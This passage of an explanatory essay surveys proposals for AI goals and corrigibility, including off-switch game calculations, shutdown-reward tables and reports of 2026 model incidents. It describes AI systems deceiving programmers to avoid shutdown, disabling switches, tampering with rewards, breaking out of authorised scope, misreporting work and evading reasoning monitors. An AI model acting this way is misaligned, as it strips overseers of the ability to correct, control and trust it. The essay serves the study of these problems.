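
while an agent that always cheats can expect

5 + w / (1 − w)

Helping does at least as well as cheating if w is 50% or more. At 90%, for example, helping is worth 30 and cheating 14. Waser's prediction holds here because an agent with foresight sees that it will lose the other agent's help if it cheats.

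The result depends on how badly the cheat does afterwards. A very powerful machine might not have to settle for 1 per round once others stop helping it. If it can take p per round by force or by its own work, helping pays only if

w ≥ 2 / (5 − p)

| What the machine gets per round after cheating (p) | Chance of another round at which helping pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% or more |
| 2 | 67% or more |
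| 2.5 | 80% or more |
| 3 or above | None is high enough |

At p = 4 and a 90% chance of another round, cheating is worth 41 and helping is still worth 30. More foresight doesn't make helping the better choice, since the machine can tell that it will never need anybody's cooperation.

In their reply, *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways in which intelligence might make a machine kinder. Kindness might be useful to the machine, the machine might have a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that these routes are insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately prepare the way.

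Lincoln Cannon's *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010) describes a talk in which Fox explained that useful kindness depends on other agents' ability to monitor, punish and reward. Fox gave people's treatment of horses as an example of the limits of such kindness. Cannon agreed that nobody should count on benevolence appearing by itself, but pointed out that the animal rights movement is growing although animals can't threaten anyone. This is a fair point about humans, but it shows less about machines, because people who defend horses already have the sympathy that a machine might lack.

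Waser answers that many diverse agents do better than a single immense one. This amounts to a claim about the numbers in the table, that cooperation must be worth more to the machine than anything it could take alone, because other minds have ideas it would never have by itself. This may be true for a long time, but the machine might also get its diversity by building different minds of its own, and then it would not need people.

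Thompson (2025) used economic theory to defend a more limited hope. In his model, a superintelligence that only wants to acquire things stops short of taking everything under "surprisingly weak conditions". If people can flee to rival machines, competition restrains each machine. A machine with a monopoly has a stake in what people produce, so it rules them as a rational autocrat instead of ruining them. Even a machine with no long-term stake may prefer to trade, because people can withhold what they have not yet made. All these mechanisms keep p low by making people useful to the machine. Even at their best they leave people under an autocrat, and they would weaken if the machine could make the same things itself with fewer resources.

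If builders succeed in giving a machine cooperation as its supergoal, it will cooperate whether or not it benefits from doing so. Waser hoped that if they got the goal slightly wrong, self-interest would lead the machine back to cooperation. By Fox and Shulman's argument, a machine that nobody can threaten may lack that incentive. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, drew the opposite lesson from Waser's and returned to the idea of a machine that maximises what humans value, with proof that it will keep those values as it improves itself.

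### Tidying up what people believe

Goertzel disliked the idea of a machine telling Fred what he "really" wants, so *Coherent Aggregated Volition* starts from what people choose today. On his definition, Fred's volition is to murder Steve and marry Susie. The machine would describe each person by a set of goals and beliefs, since many goals make sense only in the light of certain beliefs. It would then search for a new set that does well on four criteria:

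- logical consistency
- compactness (a short description is enough to state it)
- average similarity to the sets people now hold
- evidence for the beliefs it contains

The machine would presumably reject Fred's plan because hardly anyone else wants to kill Steve. It wouldn't have to predict that Fred will outgrow his hatred.

Much depends on how the machine weighs the criteria. Suppose most people think cruelty to animals is wrong, accept factory farms, and believe that farm animals hardly suffer. The machine is considering three replacements, with scores invented for this example:

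| Proposed set | Consistency | Compactness | Similarity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose cruelty, keep factory farms | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Oppose cruelty, close factory farms | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Stop caring about animals | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The result depends on how the four criteria are weighted, even when the people and the evidence stay the same. If all four have equal weight, closing the farms wins with an average of about 0.68. If similarity counts for 70% and the others for 10% each, keeping the farms wins with 0.77. If consistency and compactness count for 40% each and the others for 10% each, dropping the machine's concern for animals wins with 0.86.

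Goertzel called this freedom "a feature not a bug". He suspected that CEV would need as many arbitrary settings if anyone wrote it out precisely, and he expected different groups to argue for different settings. An open argument about weights is better than a hidden choice, but a machine acting for everybody can use only one set of weights at a time, and a bad set would affect everyone. Goertzel suggested that builders could also make a group of machines with different settings.

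His proposal's main advantage is that people could start testing it. He thought programmers could already try it on simple software agents whose goals and beliefs are logical statements, though applying it to humanity would probably require detailed brain scans. The goal could also change as people change, so Fred could make up his own mind about Susie.

A machine that stays close to present opinion also takes on present faults. Goertzel admitted that his method would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would. In a society that approved of slavery, a machine using his method would have a reason to keep slavery, and the evidence criterion would help only where the approval rested on factual mistakes. He suggested using the views people hold in a reflective mood, which might remove some rage but probably not prejudices that people hold calmly.

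### From averaging to blending

Two years later, Goertzel and Pitt renamed the idea coherent blended volition, because readers had taken "aggregated" to mean an average. A blend keeps the essential parts of several views and combines them into something new. If half a town wants to save a forest and the other half wants jobs in logging, an average would cut down half the trees, while a blend might employ the loggers to look after the forest. A blend succeeds if everyone agrees that it includes enough of what mattered in their own view.

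Goertzel and Pitt also wanted people to reconcile their views together, with help from the internet, whereas CEV leaves this to software. Their model was a method that had helped end apartheid peacefully in South Africa, in which opponents imagined possible futures together in great detail. People who do this get to know each other, and they have to discuss particular situations instead of slogans. An AI system might moderate the discussion or summarise the views of a large panel between rounds, much as the Habermas Machine later did for small British groups.

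Unlike every method that relies on a prediction, this one lets the participants read the blend and reject it before anyone gives it to a machine. But eight billion people can't all meet to explore the future, so somebody has to choose representatives. If every participant must be satisfied, the most stubborn can hold out for more than their share. Otherwise, the organisers have to decide whose objections to ignore. Goertzel and Pitt themselves noted that online discussion tends to be brief and to bring together people who already agree.

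They also recommended giving the machine a stable, hierarchical goal system, so a blended top goal could still be a single point of failure. However, they offered blending as one of nine ways to improve the odds and did not believe that anyone could guarantee a Friendly AI.

### Learning from happiness

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) explained the theory behind his idea that machines could learn about happiness from people's faces and voices. He saw a mind as mainly a set of interacting learning processes, each driven by a reward. People can't change the competitive motives that evolution gave them, but designers can choose what rewards a machine. If the machine is rewarded when the people around it are happy, it can keep learning from their reactions, and nobody has to define happiness.

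A machine can obtain the reward without making people happy. Yudkowsky's tiny smiley faces were an early version of this objection, and mathematical versions followed. Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that a machine that learns from rewards will rearrange its surroundings to collect them without doing what its designers intended. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued the same year that such a machine will tamper with its own observations, as if it had taped a photograph of a smiling crowd over its camera.

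Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, accepted that these were real problems and redesigned the goal. The machine models the world using both what it observes and a record of its own actions, then scores the state of the world in that model. If it tapes a photograph over the camera, the record includes that action, so the model doesn't treat the photograph as evidence about the people outside. The machine would lose information without gaining anything.

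Hibbard still faced a circular problem. A machine needs to be powerful to learn human values accurately, but a powerful machine isn't safe until it has learned them. He therefore divided the work between two systems.

The learning system only watches. Many separate AI systems of roughly human ability talk to people, and the learner uses the record h of everything that happens to find the best model of the world, including a model of each person. It chooses the program q that maximises

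P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|)

where P(h | q) is the probability that q would have produced the record and |q| is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit must make the record at least four times as likely to be worth including. Hibbard proved that the learner has no reason to do anything except report the best model. The record is already complete when it starts calculating, and it makes no predictions about what its report will cause. The proof takes for granted that the systems talking to people are safe, so somebody must already know how to build safe AI of human ability.

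A separate acting system then uses these models to judge possible futures. Hibbard first considered having a model of each person as she would be in a given future rate that future from 0 to 1. He saw that this would reward the machine for making people easy to please, as the recommendation system did with Bob. His solution was to have the model of each person as she is today explore a simulation of the future and rate it. If the machine would turn Fred into a man who loves staring at a wall, the future Fred would rate his life 1, but today's Fred might rate it 0.05.

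He closed another loophole by averaging over a fixed list of people alive at the start, so the machine gains nothing by creating new people who are easily satisfied. He also applied a curve that rises more slowly at higher ratings. With the curve 4u − u², for example, raising someone's rating from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.35 to the total, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.23. The machine therefore has more reason to help those who are worst off.

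This is the most complete calculation in any of these proposals, and it blocks the frauds Hibbard had in mind. But it still treats a person's rating as a sign of what she values, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no record of behaviour can prove this kind of assumption. The simulated visit is short, so Fred may miss a harm that takes decades to appear. The machine also searches an enormous number of futures for those the models rate highest, and some may rate highly only because the models are wrong about people. Gao's team found this pattern on a small scale when they optimised language models against imitation judges.

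Updating the goal is also difficult. If the machine uses today's ratings forever, it locks in today's opinions. Hibbard wanted it to relearn its model from time to time, but its actions will have influenced the people it relearns from. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) discusses this problem and proposes estimating and reducing the chance of failure, since he thought it hard to prove that such a system is ethical. He called his design "collectivist and intrusive", which went against his somewhat libertarian instincts, but he feared that competing AI systems would be more dangerous. The machine's goal is much better protected than the goal he proposed in 2001, but everyone still depends on one set of models and one formula.

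### Doing what is right

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed telling a superintelligence to do what is morally right. The programmers wouldn't need to know what that is. People have argued about ethics for thousands of years without settling it, and a superintelligence might do better. The programmers also wouldn't have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate or how to combine them. If 80% of humanity voted to allow the torture of innocent minds, the machine would refuse, provided such torture is in fact wrong.

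That proviso is important because the instruction has a definite meaning only if some actions really are right and others wrong, whatever anyone thinks of them. Philosophers disagree about whether this view, called moral realism, is true. The machine must also be able to discover the moral facts, and its programmers must manage to define its goal in terms of them. A machine that learned the phrase "morally right" from the way people use it might learn only what people call right.

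Some people think a superintelligence would behave morally without any such instruction. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung examines two arguments for this. One is that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other. The other combines moral realism with moral internalism, the view that anyone who judges an action to be right is thereby motivated to do it. Dung rejects the second argument and expects that a superintelligence with bad final goals would usually keep them, however good it was at moral judgement. Bostrom's proposal needs realism but not internalism, because the programmers would give the AI its motive to act morally.

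Even if the machine found the moral truth, people might not survive. If the right action is always the one that produces the most pleasure, the machine should convert all the matter it can reach, including human bodies, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. People's protests would give it no reason to stop, because on that theory it would be making no mistake. A machine running CEV would at least have to take their horror into account.

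Bostrom's alternative was to have the machine follow humanity's CEV only where doing so is morally permissible. If ethics allows an agent to do less than the best, people could refuse to become raw material for pleasure. He imagined keeping our galaxy for people and turning the other hundred billion over to producing pleasure, which would reduce the total pleasure by about one part in a hundred billion. A moral theory with even a little tolerance would permit this, but one on which anything short of the best is wrong would forbid it, and the machine would again have to do only what is right.

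Combining human wishes with moral limits gives some protection. Requiring every action to pass both tests could stop the machine from carrying out a cruel majority's wishes or creating a bleak future that morality permits but people don't want. But the builders would have to define morality as well as work out how to extrapolate and combine people's wishes, and one machine would interpret both tests. If it misunderstood what human suffering is, it could misjudge both what people want and what morality permits.

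Bostrom added an instruction to shut down in a controlled way if moral realism is false or if the goal turns out to have no clear meaning. That would stop a machine that concluded there were no moral facts, but not one that wrongly believed it had found them.

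## Does it help if the machine is unsure of its goal or accepts correction?

A machine that is certain of its goal has no reason to listen to anyone who disagrees, even if the goal is wrong. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed building machines that serve human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, and that learn about them from what people do. Researchers call this an assistance game, in which the person and the machine share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows them directly.

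Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a babysitting robot told to take the children to the park every Saturday. One Saturday the park is on fire, and their mother barricades the door and screams at the robot to stop. A robot with a fixed goal has to treat her as an obstacle, but one that is trying to do what she wants, and is unsure what that is, learns from her reaction that she doesn't want the children to go.

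Yudkowsky had a similar aim in 2001, when he treated the content of a machine's supergoal as a hypothesis. Russell and his colleagues worked out mathematically when a machine unsure of its goal would let people switch it off.

### A switch that carries information

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues imagined a robot that wants whatever is best for a person but doesn't know whether its plan is good. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or describe the plan to her and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

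Suppose the plan is worth +1 to her with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and she always judges correctly, she permits the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6. If she errs with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

The robot therefore waits if e is below 0.4, so it would defer even to someone who is wrong a third of the time. Her decision is valuable because it depends on whether the plan is good. If lightning hit the switch half the time instead, waiting would be worth only 0.1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch and act.

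The robot becomes harder to stop as it grows more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Robot waits if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 − e | 40% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.8 − e | 20% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.95 − e | 5% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 − e | 1% |

A robot that favours its plan will defer only to someone it expects to be wrong less often than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is perfectly rational, the robot never gains by disabling its off switch, however confident it is. But they did not think a machine should defer to everyone. If a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, for example, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. The worry is that a superintelligent machine might judge every adult to be just as unfit to switch it off.

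People may judge better when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this with a formula. On one setting, the person mistakenly permits a plan that leaves her 1 point worse off 27% of the time, but one that leaves her 5 points worse off only 0.7% of the time. This would make deferring to her most attractive for the plans that matter most. The assumption may not hold, though, because plans with higher stakes, such as reorganising an economy, can also be harder to judge.

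Designers could also make the machine less sure of itself than its evidence warrants. It would then defer more, but it would be less useful, and the loss would grow with the number of options it had.

### When the machine has finished learning

A machine that keeps learning what people want will become less unsure of its goal, and so have less reason to accept correction. It may resist correction even while it is still unsure, because it can foresee that it will learn more. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

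Suppose the machine is still only 60% confident but can also disable the switch, study the person, and then decide for itself. If it would then decide wrongly 2% of the time, this option is worth 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.58. Waiting for her decision is worth only 0.5 if she errs 10% of the time. The machine will therefore disable the switch, even though waiting is worth more than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their game leaves this option out, because the robot can learn only from the person's decision.

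The problem is hard to fix. *Problem of Fully Updated Deference* explains that the machine will let people take over only if it thinks their actions are a fairly good guide to the goal it is meant to serve. But if they are, it can learn the goal by watching people instead. Designers could make it believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, but then it would have no reason to defer to people. Doubts that can never be resolved don't guarantee lasting caution either, because the machine will eventually act on the average of the remaining possibilities.

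If the machine's studies lead it to the right goal, people may lose little when they can no longer switch it off. The danger is that it studies people carefully and still ends up serving a different goal. Astral Codex Ten describes a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People are useful to it while it is unsure of the colour, but once they tell it the answer is red, it has no further reason to keep them alive.

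### Would it ever be that wrong?

Russell replied that a machine could be certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had ruled out everything better from the start. He is right about the probabilities, and a machine with very broad doubts can recover from a poor first guess. A goal that starts with a probability of zero stays there whatever the machine observes, but one that starts at one in a million reaches about even odds after 20 observations if each is twice as likely under that goal as under its rivals.

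He also pointed out that people might object to the machine disabling the switch and studying them. Unless the machine is certain that its studies are harmless, it has a reason to ask first.

Yudkowsky answered that the machine will stop learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which may be long before it is certain. He expected any learning rule people now know how to write to lead the machine to a goal so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about. He wrote that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that wouldn't let people correct it, though nobody would need to.

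Part of this disagreement is about how to measure an error. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the machine would resist correction even if its goal differed from the right one by only 0.1%. Russell thought this would hardly matter, because people would still get at least 99.9% of the benefit and would be far better off than on their own. But he measured the difference by its results, which makes it small by definition. Leaving out 0.1% of the right goal could still be ruinous if nothing else can replace what is missing.

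### A mistake in the sign

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed what happens when the programmers do make a mistake that the machine cannot learn its way out of. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the mathematical framework behind assistance games.)

In his example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only she knows which. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers have put a plus sign where there should be a minus, so that the machine scores the −50 as +54. A machine with this error calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she tells it.

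The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers her average score across all cases by 2.5 points. She can't gain more than 2 points in any other case, so she would do better not to use the machine. An off switch makes no difference, because even if the faulty machine recognizes that she wants it to stop, its own scoring rates stopping poorly.

Carey then supposed that the programmers hard-code the machine to obey the switch. The person can now expect 0.9 points, because she gets 1 if the machine is sound and 0 if she has to stop it. But if the machine can reach the risky action by a route where the switch doesn't work, the faulty version takes that route and her gain disappears.

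He also looked at a proposal to have the machine follow orders for a while and check whether its model predicts them. If the model fails the check, the machine keeps obeying. This catches many errors, but not those in the part of the model that does the checking. Suppose the machine can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It will see the person choosing "the action" every time, conclude that it predicts her perfectly, and start causing harm as soon as the trial ends.

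Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the machine was badly wrong. A great deal would depend on that module, but it would be much easier to check than a theory of human wishes.

Other mistakes about people may do less damage than a reversed sign. *Human irrationality* (2021), a paper that simulated machines inferring the preferences of biased people, offers some support for Russell. A machine inferred preferences very badly when it assumed that short-sighted people made random errors. It often did much better when it knew what kind of bias people had but was wrong about the details. Designers may therefore not need a perfect model of human error, though they still need to know what kinds of error to expect.

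### What should it cost to press the button?

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, wanted a machine that would accept correction even when its programmers had made a mistake about its goal. Such a machine, which they called corrigible, lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them. It doesn't deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure breaks, the machine repairs it or at least tells them, and any new machines it builds are corrigible too. Soares and colleagues thought that failing to achieve this would be reason enough to abandon a project.

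In the simplest case, a machine has an ordinary task and a shutdown button, and it receives a separate reward for shutting down if someone presses the button. It is hard to decide how big that reward should be.

Suppose the task is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The machine can leave them alone, deceive them so that the chance falls to 10%, or alarm them so that it rises to 90%. Either trick takes some effort, which reduces the value of the task to 9. The machine's expected scores are:

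| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Deceive them | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for shutting down is too small, the machine hides its faults to avoid being stopped. If the reward is too large, the machine misbehaves on purpose so that someone will stop it. When shutting down is worth exactly as much as the task, the machine does neither, but only because both take effort. It still has no incentive to keep the shutdown button working. Carey pointed out that such a machine might dismantle the button for a trivial gain, such as spare parts.

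Adding a penalty for deception doesn't remove the motive either. The machine would then search for ways of influencing people that don't fit the programmers' definition of deception. Soares and colleagues compared the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to stop it burning bread. They wanted a machine that never had the motive, but none of their designs met all their requirements.

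Later work has both tried to solve the problem and redefined it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that the machine must never encourage people to shut it down, because doing so might be right if its actions would lead to catastrophe. It also makes the duty to shut down depend on the circumstances. This is sensible, since a surgical robot shouldn't stop halfway through an operation, but it allows the machine to dispute whether the circumstances require it to shut down.

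*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a class of problems where the machine can shut down and receive nothing from then on, or tamper with its reward and receive more than twice the best ordinary amount at every later step. The proof doesn't show that every machine will resist shutdown, because a reward function may work well in a particular problem, and designers may not have to build a machine that maximises one stream of rewards. An agent that judged tampering by its original goal would also have less reason to tamper, though it could still have a reason to avoid shutdown.

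### A limited machine first

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed CEV for the first superintelligence, with an off switch that the programmers could use until the final launch. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) presented corrigibility as a new problem area in Friendly AI research. Yudkowsky came to believe that CEV was unsuitable for a first system and that a limited machine that people could correct should come earlier.

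His exchange with Russell shows the reason. A machine that acts on its own understanding of what is good, which Yudkowsky calls a sovereign, has to be right about what is good. Astral Codex Ten says nobody realistically expects to get this right on the first try, or on the thousandth. *Problem of Fully Updated Deference* adds that, as of 2017, nobody had produced a formal rule for learning human values that survived immediate criticism. It mentions CEV as an informal suggestion that nobody seems able to write as a simple formula.

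With this change, Yudkowsky conceded much to Waser and Karnofsky, who had objected to relying on an untested theory, because people could test a correctable machine, find its faults and build a better one. But he didn't give up the idea of a sovereign, so people would still have to decide what goal to give it. His new plan also takes time, which people may not have if someone else builds a powerful machine that nobody can correct.

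### Correction as the only goal

The conflict over the shutdown button arises because the machine has another goal. In 2024, the researcher Max Harms proposed making corrigibility the machine's only goal, though he later had reservations. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) develops the idea for large trained models. The machine would aim to make its principal, the person or group in charge, better able to understand, guide and change it. It would explain its own flaws, ask for advice before doing anything irreversible, and accept shutdown without resistance. It would protect itself only because its principal might want to use it again, and an order to shut down would immediately remove that reason.

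If this works, small mistakes in the goal may be easier to fix than they would be with CEV. A machine that slightly misunderstands humanity's wishes will defend its mistake, but one that slightly misunderstands correction may still accept it, depending on the mistake. A machine that took its principal's control too seriously might interrupt him every hour to explain its calculations, and he could tell it to stop. It would be much harder to correct a machine that persuaded him to agree with it and mistook this for increasing his control, because he would be satisfied.

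The machine would also still have one supergoal, and everything it did would now depend on its principal as well. CEV was meant to give nobody on the project special power after the launch. But a perfectly corrigible machine would help whoever controlled it, including a dictator or someone who had stolen the password.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which studies goals that accept updates, warns that people could use the updates to turn a machine away from a goal that benefits society and towards their own interests. It therefore recommends care over who may change the goal and how, and suggests that regulation or oversight bodies might help.

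Some of the danger depends on how many people must agree to a decision about the machine. Suppose three people have authority over it, and each has an independent 10% chance of making a terrible decision. If any one of them can change the goal, there is a 27% chance that at least one will make a terrible change. If all three must agree, the chance is 0.1%. The opposite rule is better for the off switch, because if any one of them can press it, a dangerous machine will keep running only if all three miss the danger. But three people who work for the same company and read the same report written by the machine are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

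Correctability therefore moves part of the single point of failure from the goal to the operators. This helps if the operators can find and undo their own mistakes, since a machine with a fixed goal would prevent them from doing so. It helps everyone else less, unless they have some say over the operators.

### Staying within scope

Evidence from current models is mixed on how well training produces this behaviour. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish found that unfinished tasks can make some leading language models resist shutdown. This resembles the case in which shutting down is worth less than the task, but it doesn't prove that the models made such a calculation. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites their result and offers a way to turn records of a model's work into shutdown tests.

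A model that accepts human authority has to stay within the limits of what people have asked it to do, as well as accept a shutdown order. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the public version, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

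A perfect score on one test can be misleading, especially when the company that trained the model also wrote the test. In simulations, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports this result and an incident on 20 September, when a different OpenAI model got around a restriction on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run.

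Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes continued working without asking for permission and had given inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was less inclined than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, and Mint describes a trade-off between this persistence and staying within authorised limits. A model that learns to get past obstacles may also try to get past a lack of permission.

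OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. In all these cases people could still stop the model, withhold it or train another, so it remained correctable in the most basic sense.

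But people can correct only what they notice. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. These findings make good test results weaker evidence that the model would accept correction, though they don't show that it was planning to resist.

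Developers also have reasons not to want a model that asks about everything. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested instructions that tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working. They also tell it to stop and ask if the scope of the task changes significantly, if it is stuck, or if the user has to make a decision, and to check before doing anything destructive. The off-switch game has no penalty for asking, although in practice questions take up a user's time. If the robot is 95% sure that its plan is good, a penalty of 0.05 per question is enough to remove its reason for asking, even if the person it would ask is never wrong.

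## Can safety be spread over many rules, values and systems?

A correctable machine still depends on one goal and on the people who control it. Other writers would replace the single goal with several safeguards, so that if one fails, another can still prevent the harm. Engineers call this redundancy, and it is why airliners have more than one engine.

Suppose two safeguards each fail one time in ten, and disaster strikes only if both fail. If their failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. But safeguards can share a flaw, such as a faulty sensor or a mistaken assumption, that disables several of them at once. This is called a common-cause failure. If a shared cause accounts for half of each safeguard's failures, both fail about one time in twenty.

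Let p be the chance that a safeguard fails, s the share of its failures that come from the common cause, and n the number of safeguards. Then

chance that all fail ≈ sp + ((1 − s)p)ⁿ

Adding safeguards quickly shrinks the second term but does nothing to the first. If p is 10%, the results are:

| Number of safeguards | No shared failures | A tenth shared | Half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
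| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

With half the failures shared, going from two safeguards to five achieves almost nothing. Removing the shared cause would achieve far more.

### A norm for each job

There is a mathematical argument for a single target. Suppose that everyone's preferences, and the machine's, obey the standard axioms for choosing between gambles, that everyone has the same beliefs, and that the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The economist John Harsanyi proved that the machine's utility function must then be a weighted sum of everyone's:

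U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who doubt that people's preferences are complete enough to be summed, also have practical objections. A machine that maximised the sum would have to work out what billions of people want and coordinate production to supply it, as a central planner must. Markets can sometimes do this with far less calculation. No developer with a realistic chance of building such a machine has an incentive to make it impartial, because they all depend on investors and governments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a "tyranny of creator values" is the more likely result.

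They would instead give each system norms suited to its job, negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a chatbot would avoid harmful language. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up these answers would favour allowing the copying, but a norm for the chatbot could give copyright holders a veto.

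A machine can learn a limited set of norms more easily than everyone's wishes, and people who want different things may still accept the same norm if they all gain from it. Mistakes may also spread less, because a bad rule for shopping assistants need not affect self-driving cars.

If people can't agree, each group can run its own system, provided the system has little effect on outsiders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that disagreement over systems with large effects on others could lead to destructive conflict. They hope people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards, and they suggest that a machine could follow norms people would agree to if they bargained. Somebody would then have to predict an agreement that nobody has made, which is a smaller version of CEV's problem.

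Norms can also conflict within one job. If a patient tells an AI medical assistant that he means to drive home despite his seizures, confidentiality requires it to keep quiet, but public safety requires it to warn someone. The assistant could refuse to do anything that any norm forbids, but in this case doing nothing also breaks a norm. That policy would also block many good actions. If each of 20 norms wrongly blocks 2% of them, independently of the others, together the norms block about a third.

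### Disagreement as the normal case

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, reject the idea that reasonable people with enough time and information would end up with the same ethics, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They point out that many disagreements persist among educated, well-informed people, and they name CEV as an example of the approach they oppose.

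This is slightly unfair to Yudkowsky, who accepted that humanity's wishes might not cohere and wanted the machine to give up if they didn't. But that doesn't answer Leibo and colleagues' further objection that CEV, even as an ideal nobody can reach, gives the opinions of imaginary, improved people authority over those of actual people, and treats present disagreements as errors to remove.

They would rather ask how people who disagree can live together. Strangers with different destinations can cross a city safely because they follow the same traffic laws, and opponents in a legislature can pass a budget without sharing a philosophy. For AI, this would mean giving systems more information about their surroundings, since a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from technical support. Communities would also shape the norms of the systems they use, and constant feedback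 would keep those norms up to date. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority.

Leibo and colleagues assume that machines' goals will never fully match people's, so they want institutions that stop any one machine or alliance from gaining overwhelming power. To deal with machines that manipulate the feedback, they propose decentralised feedback that gets stronger when something tries to manipulate it. This is a good aim but not yet a method. They also allow developers to adapt many specialised systems from one base model, whose provider would maintain the basic safety guardrails. A flaw in that model could then reach every community at once, even if their norms were very different.

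A single model can also express many values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines three ways of doing this. Asked about assisted dying, an Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerable model answers from a chosen perspective, such as a Catholic one. A distributional model gives answers in the same proportions as a population, so if 60% of people support assisted dying, 60% of its answers do too. An Overton-pluralistic model needs a definition of "reasonable", which may be hard to supply, according to the paper.

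One method, Modular Pluralism, has a main model consult several others that represent different communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Modular Pluralism needs another model to summarise their responses, and proposes training one small model to give the different perspectives itself. Either way, one model writes the final answer the user reads. In *VITAL* (2025), a test on health questions, simply prompting a model produced answers that covered more values than Modular Pluralism's did.

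### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009, in *Prefer Law to Values*, that people could live among robots much as they live among strangers. Someone choosing a country to retire to wants cheap goods and protection from thieves, and cares much less about its citizens' values. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them as law-abiding trading partners. Later, when people have few useful skills left, they would be like retirees living on their savings. Hanson thought this could go well if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people, presumably because robbing people would then weaken the robots' own protection.

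But the powerful can enforce a law among themselves and exclude everyone else. Slave-owning societies protected owners' property while treating slaves as property. The argument also works only if there are many robots, since a machine without peers has nobody to keep the peace with. One reader replied to Hanson that the law would have to include effective ways to prevent centralised power. Another asked why builders who can make robots value obeying the law shouldn't give them other values as well.

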